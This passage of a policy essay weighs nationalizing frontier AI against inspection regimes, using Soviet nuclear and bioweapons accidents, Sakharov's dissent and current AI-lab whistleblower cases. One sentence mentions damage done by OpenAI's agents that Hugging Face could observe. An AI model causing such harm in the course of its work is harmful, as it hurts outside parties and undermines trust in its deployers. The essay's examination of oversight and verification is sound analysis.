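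Arms inspectors mostly check whether a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competing firms and finds that, when the risk of disaster is high enough, each firm would stop if and only if its rivals stopped. When the firms cannot see one another clearly, they end up in a war of attrition, each carrying on in the hope that the others will quit first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites related work in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A government that wants a pause therefore needs to prove its own restraint to its rival. Soviet and American leaders could do this for missiles but not for biological weapons.

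### Does a deal with China require nationalization?

The August essay for left-wing organizers calls for some form of nationalization before any slowdown deal with China, arguing that existing laws are too weak to verify or enforce one. The essay is right that a government cannot promise to slow AI development if it cannot see what its own companies are doing or stop them.

But a government can get those powers without buying or seizing anything. Soviet inspectors monitored the privately run Hercules plant in Utah. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has bound the United States since 1997, also requires private chemical plants to admit international inspectors. The government needs legal authority to direct the companies and let inspectors in. The essay's milder proposal, to put officials inside private laboratories, would supply much of that authority. Full public ownership would add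 little beyond removing owners who might resist.

Belfield describes how inspection of private developers could work. Companies would first have to tell the government about large data centres and planned training runs. Auditors would then receive anonymous reports on how the data centres were using their chips. They could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not respond in time might be running part of an undeclared training run. Later, inspectors could visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips. An international agency would monitor each country's system, and countries that refused to take part could not import the most advanced chips.

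This plan assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful if better algorithms reduced that need, or if developers learned to spread training across many small sites. AI would then be harder to police, just as germ weapons are harder to police than missiles, and nationalizing American companies would not help anyone find a hidden Chinese project.

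In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes the race between a handful of companies from the race between the United States and China. He would start with the two governments, and argues that an arms-control agreement between them would also make the companies less ruthless. He thinks China has reason to talk now because it is behind and fears an American attack. The Soviet Union, by contrast, would not discuss limits on its missiles until it had caught up.

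Ferguson may be too hopeful about the companies. If they race mainly for profit, better relations with China will not stop them, which is presumably why he also wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Improving relations first still makes more sense than nationalizing first, because it directly reduces hostility between the two countries, which merging the American companies under government control could increase.

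A state project might also be harder to inspect than the companies it replaced. After 1991, foreigners eventually gained access to Biopreparat's plants through American and European funding to convert them to civilian work, and could confirm that the plants had changed. The Soviet military's three main germ laboratories, which had belonged to the same state, never opened, and Russia still keeps outsiders out. If the American government moved frontier AI from commercial data centres into a classified weapons laboratory, it would be asking China to trust a similarly closed site.

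## Whether state ownership hides danger

Officials who close a weapons site to foreign inspectors usually close it to its neighbours too. The charge that the Soviet state hid danger rests mainly on three accidents: a nuclear waste explosion in 1957, an anthrax leak in 1979 and the destruction of a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986. How much harm the secrecy did depends partly on who knew of each danger, who did not, and what the people who did not know could have done with a warning.

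### The waste explosion at Kyshtym

On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant, near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. Its cooling system had failed, and the waste heated and dried until its salts detonated. By the usual estimate, the blast released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell on or near the plant, but about 2 million curies drifted north-east in a plume some 300 kilometres long.

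The plant's managers and their ministry knew about the accident at once. Within ten days the authorities moved about 1,100 people out of the nearest villages. They eventually resettled more than 10,000, but most of the others stayed on contaminated land for at least eight months, and some for almost two years. Officials did not tell them why they had to leave. A regional newspaper attributed the glow in the night sky to the northern lights.

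A warning after the explosion would have let families stop eating their own grain and drinking their cows' milk. Nobody can say with confidence how many people the delay made ill, partly because the plant had also poured waste into a nearby river for years.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in London, made the disaster public in New Scientist in 1976, assuming that Western experts already knew about it. The head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. Medvedev then gathered evidence from Soviet scientific journals, where ecologists had published many papers on radioactive strontium in lakes, fish and wild animals without saying where the contamination came from. He compared the species, the dates and the size of the affected area, and worked out that a large accident had happened in the Urals in the late 1950s.

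The Soviet government kept quiet about the explosion near Kyshtym, and so did the United States, its main enemy. The CIA had received reports of an accident there within a few years, but it published nothing until 1977, when Freedom of Information Act requests led to the release of heavily censored files. Some critics suspected the agency of wanting to protect the American nuclear industry from bad publicity. The files do not prove this, and an intelligence agency also has ordinary reasons to protect its sources.

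### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, while American officials blamed Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city.

It is still unclear who at the compound knew what, and when. Ken Alibek, who defected from Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system and that someone noticed soon afterwards, but his account is second-hand because he did not work at the compound. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the military did not inform the civilian authorities and told hospitals only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease.

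In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official version in the United States. They described 96 human cases, 79 from eating tainted meat and 17 from skin contact, with 64 deaths, all among those who had eaten the meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found the account plausible but wanted more evidence. They got it on visits in 1992 and 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

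The KGB had confiscated the hospital records. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of families due compensation, interviews with relatives, gravestones, and notes that local pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies. They identified 77 victims, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived. They then tested the meat story as follows:

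1. **Where the victims were.** They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77 victims, including some survivors. When they mapped where these people had probably spent their days in the first week of April, 57 fell within a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, which made 60 of 66.
2. **When they were there.** Five victims who lived and worked in other parts of the city had attended classes for army reservists inside the strip. The classes began on Monday, April 2.
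3. **Which way the wind blew.** Records from the city's airport showed a northerly wind along the line of the strip for most of April 2. The wind came from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month.
4. **Where animals died.** Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres from the compound.

Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought and ate it, rather than along the path of the wind. The autopsies also pointed to inhaled spores. The team estimated that the compound had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores. They could not find out what its staff had been working on or how the spores escaped, or explain why none of the victims was younger than 24.

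This is the clearest case of silence leading to deaths. The first death with a known date was on April 8, six days after the leak, and doctors confirmed anthrax only on April 11. The team's case list shows that at least 21 people had died by the end of that day. Antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them soon after breathing in the spores, and only about 7,000 people lived in the part of the city with the highest estimated exposure. If the compound had warned the city on April 2, doctors might have given most of them antibiotics in time.

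Once the city's health workers knew they were dealing with anthrax, they gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80% of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. But because of the meat story, they also pursued the wrong source. Officials stopped vehicles to burn uninspected meat, and police shot stray dogs.

### What was wrong with the Chernobyl reactor

Chernobyl is the best documented of the three accidents, because Soviet investigators eventually refuted their own government's account. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, by a group of safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl.

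The Chernobyl reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet design. Graphite slowed the neutrons, which kept the chain reaction going, and water carried off the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons, which weakly restrained the reaction. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and the extra heat made more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles "voids" and say that such a reactor has a positive void coefficient. In most Western reactors the water itself slows the neutrons, so losing it tends to stop the reaction.

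The effect was small or negative with fresh fuel, but it grew as the fuel burned and staff removed extra absorbers. The designers had chosen to burn the fuel for a long time to save money. They calculated that the reactor would shut itself down if all its cooling water turned to steam. Later calculations showed that this would instead add about five times the reactivity at which a reactor becomes uncontrollable.

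The second defect was in the control rods, which absorbed neutrons and slowed the reaction when operators lowered them into the core. A length of graphite hung below most of the rods, and when a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. If enough rods were fully raised, an emergency shutdown could at first increase the power, and the rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

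On the night of April 26, 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The reactor's power had dropped far below the planned level, and they had raised most of the control rods to bring it back up. The rods left in the core were equivalent to six to eight fully inserted ones, below the minimum of 15. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the power surged and destroyed the reactor.

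The IAEA's advisers consider the control-rod effect "probably a decisive contributory factor" but say nobody knows for certain what started the surge. In Nuclear Engineering International, Anatoly Dyatlov, who was in charge of the test, disputed parts of their analysis, including the claim that water boiling at the bottom of the core had made the reactor unstable. Both defects were real, and the disagreement is about the exact sequence of events.

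### Who had been warned

People inside the Soviet nuclear industry had found both defects years earlier. Most of the history below comes from Steinberg's commission.

| Date | What they found | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1975 | An accident at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, damaged fuel and released radioactivity. Members of a ministry commission understood that the design was to blame. | The official explanation was a badly made fuel channel. Nobody told the staff of other plants the real cause. |
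| 1976 | The Kurchatov Institute, the RBMK's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. | Designers installed one only after the Chernobyl accident. |
| February 1977 | The chief designer proposed a way to offset the surge from the control rods. | Most plants never adopted it, including the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. |
| September 1982 | A fuel channel broke in Chernobyl's first reactor. | The ministry removed the chief engineer and reprimanded the director without establishing the cause. |
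| Late 1983 | Start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl's fourth reactor, showed that lowering the rods could speed up the reaction. | The designers told the plants that they would limit how many rods could be fully raised, then never did so. |

Chernobyl's managers had received part of the warning. According to Forgotten Chernobyl, a website run by enthusiasts, Ignalina's operators described the control-rod effect in a letter of February 2, 1984, and Chernobyl was among the recipients. But many engineers believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and nobody changed the operating instructions.

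Some of the people who knew the reactor best kept objecting to it. Several scientists at the Kurchatov Institute had expressed concern, according to the historian David Marples (cited in Russian Life, 2016). The best known is Vladimir Volkov, who worked there on the RBMK. By Dyatlov's account, Volkov sent his superiors memos about the core and the control rods before the accident, with calculations and proposed changes, and they shelved them. After the accident he took his evidence to the prosecutors and then to Mikhail Gorbachev, and the institute shut him out. Dyatlov went to prison for the accident and had a strong motive to stress the designers' guilt, but Steinberg's commission independently found that the institute knew about the problem with the rods.

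The KGB also sent warnings, though about different problems. In February 1979 it told the party's Central Committee that builders at Chernobyl had set foundation pillars up to 150 millimetres out of line and buried damaged waterproofing (KGB, 1979). The committee filed the report. Euromaidan Press' *Kremlin knew Chernobyl was an accident waiting to happen* (2021) describes further KGB reports of problems at the plant in 1983, 1984 and 1985. These reports show that bad news could reach Moscow, but they don't prove that the Kremlin foresaw the explosion, because misaligned pillars did not cause it.

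The operators, who most needed the information, thought the 15-rod minimum was there to keep power even across the core. They did not know that the shutdown button might fail below it. A computer some 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to work out how many rods were effectively in use. According to the notes published as the Soviet Politburo's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told the country's leaders that he had not known the reason for the 15-rod rule either, or that something similar had happened at Leningrad.

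Steinberg's commission thought that the operators might have behaved differently if they had known of the danger, and that the changes proposed after the Ignalina tests might have prevented the accident. These changes required no new science, and the designers announced the main repairs less than a month and a half after the explosion, including more absorbers in the core and a larger minimum number of rods.

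About 30 plant workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident. The authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant, and announced the accident on television only after Swedish monitoring stations detected the fallout. Meanwhile, children in the affected regions drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. A United Nations scientific committee counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people exposed as children or adolescents, and attributed a large part of them to the iodine. A prompt warning not to drink fresh milk would have prevented many of these cancers at almost no cost.

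### An inspectorate without force

Until the early 1980s, the Soviet Union's nuclear safety inspectors belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for designing the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. In 1975 the ministry's inspectorate approved the safety report for Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors. Regulations required the report to list every departure from the safety rules, and it listed none. Steinberg's commission later found that the design violated nine articles of the nuclear safety code.

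The government then turned the inspectorate into a separate state committee, in 1983 according to the Politburo notes and in 1984 according to the commission. This gave the inspectors a different employer but little power. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation of the accident, told the Politburo that the committee was "working poorly". It took responsibility only for the nuclear parts of a power station. A second inspectorate dealt with pressurized pipes, and a third, inside the energy ministry, dealt with turbines.

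The fatal test involved a turbine, the pumps and the reactor, so no single inspectorate was responsible for all of it. Bryukhanov admitted that the plant had not sent the test plan to the inspectors. Shcherbina thought the plant should have, but Steinberg's commission found that the rules did not require it.

Chernobyl's fourth reactor had also gone into service in December 1983 without passing this test, which should have come before commercial operation. An inspectorate with real authority could have kept it closed. The IAEA's advisers concluded that Soviet regulators could not resist the pressure to produce electricity and were not an independent check on safety.

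### The account that blamed the operators

In August 1986 the scientist Valery Legasov led a Soviet delegation to an international meeting in Vienna. The delegates admitted that the Chernobyl reactor had a positive void coefficient, but said that the accident had required an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators. They did not mention the defect in the control rods. The IAEA's advisers found the explanation plausible and did not look for another. The following year a Soviet court sentenced Bryukhanov, Dyatlov and the chief engineer to ten years each, but no designer stood trial.

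The leadership knew more than the delegation revealed. Seven weeks before the Vienna meeting, Shcherbina told the Politburo about the control rods and called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous". Savranskaya (2020), in *Top Secret Chernobyl*, rightly presents his report as proof that the leaders knew the design was at fault, but Shcherbina still ranked the operators' mistakes as the main cause. The delegation therefore exaggerated a view that the government partly held, and left out the evidence that would have let foreigners question it.

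Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute had examined 13 possible explanations in May and June 1986 and had kept only the one involving the control rods. The institute was then responsible for preparing the Vienna report. He doesn't know why the institute gave a different explanation there, but suspects that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

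The IAEA's advisers corrected the record in 1992, reporting that some of the rules the operators had supposedly broken did not exist, including a ban on running the reactor for long at low power. They still severely criticized the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in the wrong condition. By then engineers had modified the other RBMKs to make them less dangerous, so the false account mainly harmed the operators' reputations and the public's understanding of the accident.

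The correction came from inside the state. After the accident, the inspectorate recruited engineers who had worked on the clean-up, and in 1990 its chairman put Steinberg in charge of a new investigation. The Kurchatov Institute and the RBMK's design bureau refused to hand over the reactor's data, so a deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let the investigators use the radioactively contaminated evidence from the criminal case. Many specialists from the ministry that had designed the reactor also helped. Censorship was much looser by 1990, but the state still owned the reactors, the institutes and the inspectorate. Even under state ownership, inspectors could expose the government's own designers if they wanted the truth and had a court's permission to look for it.

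### Which causes come from ownership

Four conditions kept warnings from the people who needed them: secrecy, the dual mandate, production targets, and the lack of any outsider who could read bad news and act on it. State ownership contributed to all four, but more to some than to others.

Production targets at Chernobyl depended least on state ownership. Bryukhanov received double pay for meeting his electricity quota, and his staff's pay also depended on output. Steinberg believes that money also decided the choice of reactor, because the Soviet Union wanted to save oil and gas for export and its factories could make RBMK parts more easily than the large steel vessels needed for a safer type. A private utility would have faced similar pressure, since it loses income whenever a reactor stands idle. Public ownership removes that pressure only if the government is willing to accept less electricity,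 which the Soviet government was unwilling to do.

Much of the secrecy came from weapons work. The RBMK was developed from reactors that made plutonium for bombs, under a ministry that Steinberg describes as having "absolute immunity from external oversight". Such secrecy would bind a private contractor too, but ownership still makes some difference, because a government can classify the mistakes of a project it owns, while a company can ask its employees to sign confidentiality agreements but needs the government's help to make disclosure a crime.

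State ownership also makes a dual mandate more likely, because the same government that wants the product appoints the inspectors. But a dual mandate can exist under private ownership too. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed privately owned reactors until Congress abolished it in 1974. Moving the inspectors into a separate office, as the Soviet government did shortly before the Chernobyl accident, is not enough if they can't close a plant that the government needs.

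The Soviet Union lacked outside readers because the state owned or controlled almost everything, including the newspapers, the courts and the universities. Even the Academy of Sciences offered no second opinion, since its president, Anatoly Aleksandrov, also directed the Kurchatov Institute. In a 1990 interview with the magazine Ogonek, he called Chernobyl a tragedy of his own life and recalled his horror at the complicated test the plant had attempted. In all three cases, the independent check had to come from exiles or foreigners: Medvedev in London, Meselson's team at Sverdlovsk, and the Swedish monitoring stations after Chernobyl. Nationalizing one industry in a country with a free press would not remove outside readers, though classifying the industry's work would shut many of them out.

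The Soviet leaders had not heard either. At the July meeting Gorbachev asked why the first news of the radioactive cloud had come from Sweden, and the party leader of Belarus, where much of the fallout landed, said that his republic had not received the report sent to Ukraine. Gorbachev complained that the reactor designers had escaped both scientific and party control. As with the germ weapons programme, state ownership of the laboratories did not ensure that the government knew what was happening inside them. If the American government owned OpenAI, it would have the legal right to see everything, but it would still depend on managers to report problems that might get them fired.

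### Chernobyl in arguments about AI

The evidence on Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk supports Grunewald's doubt that dangerous technology was handled more safely in the Soviet Union, but it does not show that private owners would have done better.

Other writers use Chernobyl as an example of a shock that forces governments to act. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that the head of a leading AI company told him only a disaster on that scale would bring regulation. But a disaster can lead to quick action while the people responsible still control the explanation. The Soviet government ordered repairs within weeks of the accident, but the international experts took another six years to correct the account of the operators' role.

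In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the Chernobyl reactor to illustrate a self-amplifying process that moves too fast for its operators to control. The comparison fits AI systems that might rapidly improve themselves, but the reactor's dangers were easier to identify. Soviet physicists could measure the void coefficient, calculate what the control rods would do and list the repairs, so an inspector who read their files in 1984 would have found the faults. AI developers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, so an inspector with access to every file might still miss the danger. Disclosure would therefore help less than it could have at Chernobyl, and independent testing would matter more.

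Dangerous AI is also harder to detect than a nuclear accident. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders, and Swedish instruments picked it up within two days. A company or a government can train a dangerous model and use it internally without leaving any trace that a neighbour could measure. Outsiders do sometimes notice, as when Hugging Face could see the damage that OpenAI's agents had done and was free to report it.

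The 1975 accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant may be the most useful comparison for people who want to merge the AI laboratories. Schneier and Sanders expect scientists in public laboratories to share their work once they no longer compete for investors. The Leningrad and Chernobyl plants had the same owner and the same type of reactor, and did not compete for customers. Chernobyl's staff still did not learn what had gone wrong at Leningrad, because the officials who knew had a reputation to protect and no duty to tell them.

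## Whether state ownership silences dissent

Soviet officials punished some of the scientists who brought them bad news. Vladimir Volkov's institute shut him out after he kept warning about the Chernobyl reactor, and Zhores Medvedev described the Urals explosion from exile. Andrei Sakharov is the most useful case because Soviet leaders did not always treat him as an enemy. They let him publish one objection, rejected several others, took his advice at least once, and eventually banished him without a trial.

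### Ten thousand victims per megaton

Sakharov was still designing hydrogen bombs in June 1958, when the Soviet journal Atomic Energy printed his estimate of the harm from testing them. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, worked out how many people each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually injure or kill:

1. **Neutrons.** A one-megaton explosion releases about 2.25 × 10²⁶ neutrons, whether its energy comes mostly from fission or from fusion. Nitrogen in the air absorbs them and turns into radioactive carbon-14.
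2. **Dose.** The carbon-14 enters plants, animals and people, and decays over thousands of years. Sakharov used measurements of natural carbon-14 to estimate the total dose to human tissue over that whole period, which came to 0.00075 roentgens (an older unit of radiation).
3. **Risk.** He assumed that one roentgen gives one person in 10,000 a hereditary disease. He tripled this to allow for cancer and other effects, making three in 10,000.
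4. **Population.** He expected an average of 30 billion people to be alive over the next few thousand years.

Multiplying the dose, the risk and the population gives about 6,700 victims per megaton; Sakharov, rounding differently, got 6,600. Radioactive strontium and cesium from the same explosion added about half as many more, bringing the total to roughly 10,000. He estimated that all tests up to then totaled 50 megatons, and so put the number of victims at 500,000.

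The estimate assumes that no dose of radiation is safe. If the risk is proportional to the dose, even for the smallest doses, the number of victims depends only on the total dose to humanity. Carbon-14 from fifty megatons would give a person less than 0.04 roentgens, so if doses that small were harmless, the estimate would lose nearly all of its carbon-14 victims. Sakharov defended the assumption by arguing that a single act of ionization can permanently change a gene.

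Later research broadly supports Sakharov's result. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, by the physicist von Hippel (2022), recalculates it with United Nations dose estimates and American risk estimates, which, like Sakharov's, assume no threshold. By this calculation, carbon-14 from all 440 megatons of atmospheric tests would cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses. Sakharov's method gives 3 million, partly because he overestimated the future population and underestimated the risk of cancer. Nobody will be able to detect these cases among all the others. That troubled Sakharov, who wrote that "the crime cannot be punished" because no one could prove that radiation had caused any particular death.

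Sakharov's paper suited the Soviet government at the time, which helps explain why censors let a bomb designer publish it. In March 1958 Moscow had announced that it would stop nuclear testing and challenged the United States and Britain to do the same. The paper also undercut Edward Teller, the leading American advocate of the hydrogen bomb, who had persuaded President Eisenhower that further tests would produce "clean" bombs with almost no fallout. Sakharov showed that a clean bomb would produce as much carbon-14 as any other.

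### When Soviet leaders listened

The Americans and British kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests that autumn. All three countries then paused, but in July 1961 Nikita Khrushchev told a gathering of officials and nuclear scientists that Soviet tests would start again. Sakharov passed him a note saying that this would help the Americans and damage the test-ban talks. At dinner, Khrushchev replied in front of everyone that scientists should make the bombs and leave politics to the politicians, and that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

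Sakharov kept his job and helped to design the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, the largest in history. By his own figures, it would eventually harm about half a million people.

In 1962 the Soviet Union's two bomb laboratories each planned to test a powerful device. Sakharov thought the designs so similar that the second test would harm people for nothing. He appealed to the minister in charge, then telephoned Khrushchev, who asked a colleague to look into it. The second test went ahead. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that he put his head down on his desk and wept.

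Sakharov had more success with the test-ban talks, which had stalled over how many inspections each country could make to check whether a suspicious tremor was an earthquake or an underground explosion. He urged his superiors to set that problem aside and ban tests everywhere except underground. This time, according to von Hippel, the leadership listened, and in August 1963 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

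Sakharov's influence is hard to measure, because the main account of it is his own and the idea was not new. Eisenhower had proposed a similar ban in 1959, and the Cuban missile crisis had since made both governments more eager for an agreement. But the episode shows that although Sakharov's status as a leading bomb designer got him a hearing each time, his advice succeeded only when the leadership had to give up little. In 1961 and 1962 he asked powerful people to give up tests they wanted. In 1963 he offered Khrushchev a treaty that kept foreign inspectors out and let the laboratories continue testing underground.

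In 1964, Sakharov spoke at the Academy of Sciences against electing an ally of Trofim Lysenko, the biologist whose political campaign had wrecked Soviet genetics. Khrushchev was furious, but the academicians rejected the candidate by secret ballot. The state funded the Academy, yet its members could defy the country's leader because he could not see how each had voted.

### From the laboratory to Gorky

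In 1967 Sakharov asked the leadership to accept an American proposal to limit missile defences, and to let him explain the issue in a Soviet newspaper. Officials refused. The following spring he circulated an essay that called for cooperation with the West and an end to censorship. Dutch and American newspapers printed it in July 1968, and the ministry barred him from the weapons laboratory. The essay contained no weapons data, so he had broken no secrecy rule by publishing it.

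For the next 11 years, he did research at a physics institute in Moscow while campaigning for political prisoners. In January 1980, he condemned the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Police stopped his car and put him on a plane to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. He lived there under guard for almost seven years, and doctors force-fed him when he went on hunger strike. KGB agents repeatedly stole the manuscript of his memoirs, so he had to rewrite long passages from memory. The Academy never expelled him. In December 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev telephoned to say he could return to Moscow.

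Sakharov was exiled in 1980, and his fame probably protected him from worse. Yuri Orlov, a physicist who founded a group to monitor Soviet promises on human rights, went to a labour camp in 1978. Both men received their harshest punishment after political campaigning, which the government would not have tolerated from a factory worker either. State ownership made it easier to end Sakharov's weapons career, since no rival laboratory could hire him. But his exile had much more to do with one-party rule, which let officials impose it without going to court.

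### Two American dissenters

The American bomb project also belonged to the state, and its managers did not welcome objections either. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb on Japan unless he had published surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels to protect secrecy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until August 1, and Truman almost certainly never saw it. After Hiroshima, Szilard wanted to publish the petition, but the Army classified it.

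Robert Oppenheimer, the director at Los Alamos, had opposed circulating the petition there. According to Teller, he thought scientists had no business using their prestige to influence political decisions. Khrushchev later told Sakharov something similar.

Nine years later, Oppenheimer lost his own place in government work. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against an urgent programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The charges at his 1954 security hearing included that advice, his past Communist associations and lies he had admitted telling security officers. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. The majority said they were judging his character and associations, not his views on the bomb, but other government advisers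 could see that unwelcome advice might later be listed among charges against them. In 2022 the Energy Department vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

Neither American lost his freedom. Groves had wanted to intern Szilard in 1942, but the secretary of war refused. After the war Szilard lobbied Congress, helped defeat a bill that would have left the military with great power over atomic research, and became a professor at the University of Chicago. Oppenheimer kept running the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Both institutions were private, so the government could exclude the two men from secret work but could not dismiss them from their posts. Sakharov had no comparable private institution to go to, so his second career depended on another state institute being willing to take him.

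Elections, courts and private employers made the American penalties much milder than the Soviet ones, but did not make dissent inside the programme more effective. Even in a democracy, Groves was able to delay the petition, and Truman was able to order work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

### Dissent inside the AI companies

Private AI companies can make dissent expensive, although they cannot exile dissenters. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in stock he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI later promised to let former employees keep their stock and released most of them from such agreements. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) attribute this reversal to press coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

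That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. Another open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July 2026.

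Some employees have lost their jobs after objecting. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI dismissed him partly because he sent its board a memo about poor security, while the company accused him of leaking information. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal is retaliation, and that the remaining staff form their own view of why it happened. By the end of October, 20 House Democrats were pressing OpenAI over safety researchers it had fired, asking Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until someone independent could oversee them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and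 ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew so much attention in Congress, had spent three years training models there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He left two months before any of his Anthropic stock would have vested, though he still held stock in OpenAI. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he feared what the pressure to race would lead to, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon was therefore closer to the Sakharov of 1968 than to Volkov, because he published a judgement about where the work was heading rather than exposing a particular fault.

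The reactions were very different, however. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). No Soviet laboratory chief could have answered Sakharov's essay that way. Social media and a press that neither company controls partly explain the difference.

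Cases like these cannot show how many employees stay silent, because there is no record of those who do. Fear of losing stock is probably one reason for their silence. Mills notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably already received their stock. Public ownership could remove this means of control, since a laboratory that paid civil-service salaries would have no stock to take away.

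### What classification would change

Work on frontier AI could become classified without nationalization, and this has begun. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told security agencies to develop a classified process for testing advanced models (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A company employee who learned the test results might be unable to discuss them with an outside scientist.

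Today, an AI researcher who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit and losing a fortune. Someone who gives classified information to a reporter risks up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act, and courts do not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, who worked for a private contractor at the National Security Agency, to more than five years in prison for sending a news site a single report on Russian hacking.

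Cleared workers can still report dangers to certain officials. Which law protects them from retaliation depends on who employs them:

| Worker | Does federal law protect warnings about a danger that is not illegal? | Who may hear a classified warning | Who decides a complaint of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company without government contracts | Generally not | Does not apply | A court or agency, if a specific law covers the case |
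| Employee of a defence contractor | Yes, if the danger to public health or safety is "substantial and specific" | Inspectors general and members of Congress, through secure channels | The Pentagon, then a federal court |
| Civil servant outside the intelligence agencies | Yes, by the same standard | Inspectors general, the Office of Special Counsel and Congress, through secure channels | A federal board, then an appeals court |
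| Employee or contractor of an intelligence agency | Yes, by the same standard | Inspectors general, agency heads and the congressional intelligence committees | Inspectors general and agency heads |

On paper, then, a civil servant in an unclassified national laboratory would have more protection than an employee of a purely commercial AI company has today. Some staff at companies with Pentagon contracts may already have similar protection, but it is unclear whether this covers dangers unrelated to the contract. American courts also consider how likely the harm is and how soon it may come. A researcher who warns that AI might one day cause human extinction could struggle to meet that test. So could a modern Sakharov warning of harm mostly to people who would not be born for centuries.

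The protection is weaker in practice when the government controls both the secrets and the complaints process. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying a security clearance. Congress has since banned agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation, but complaints go to inspectors general and agency heads rather than an ordinary court. The president can also replace many of the officials who are supposed to protect employees. In February 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees.

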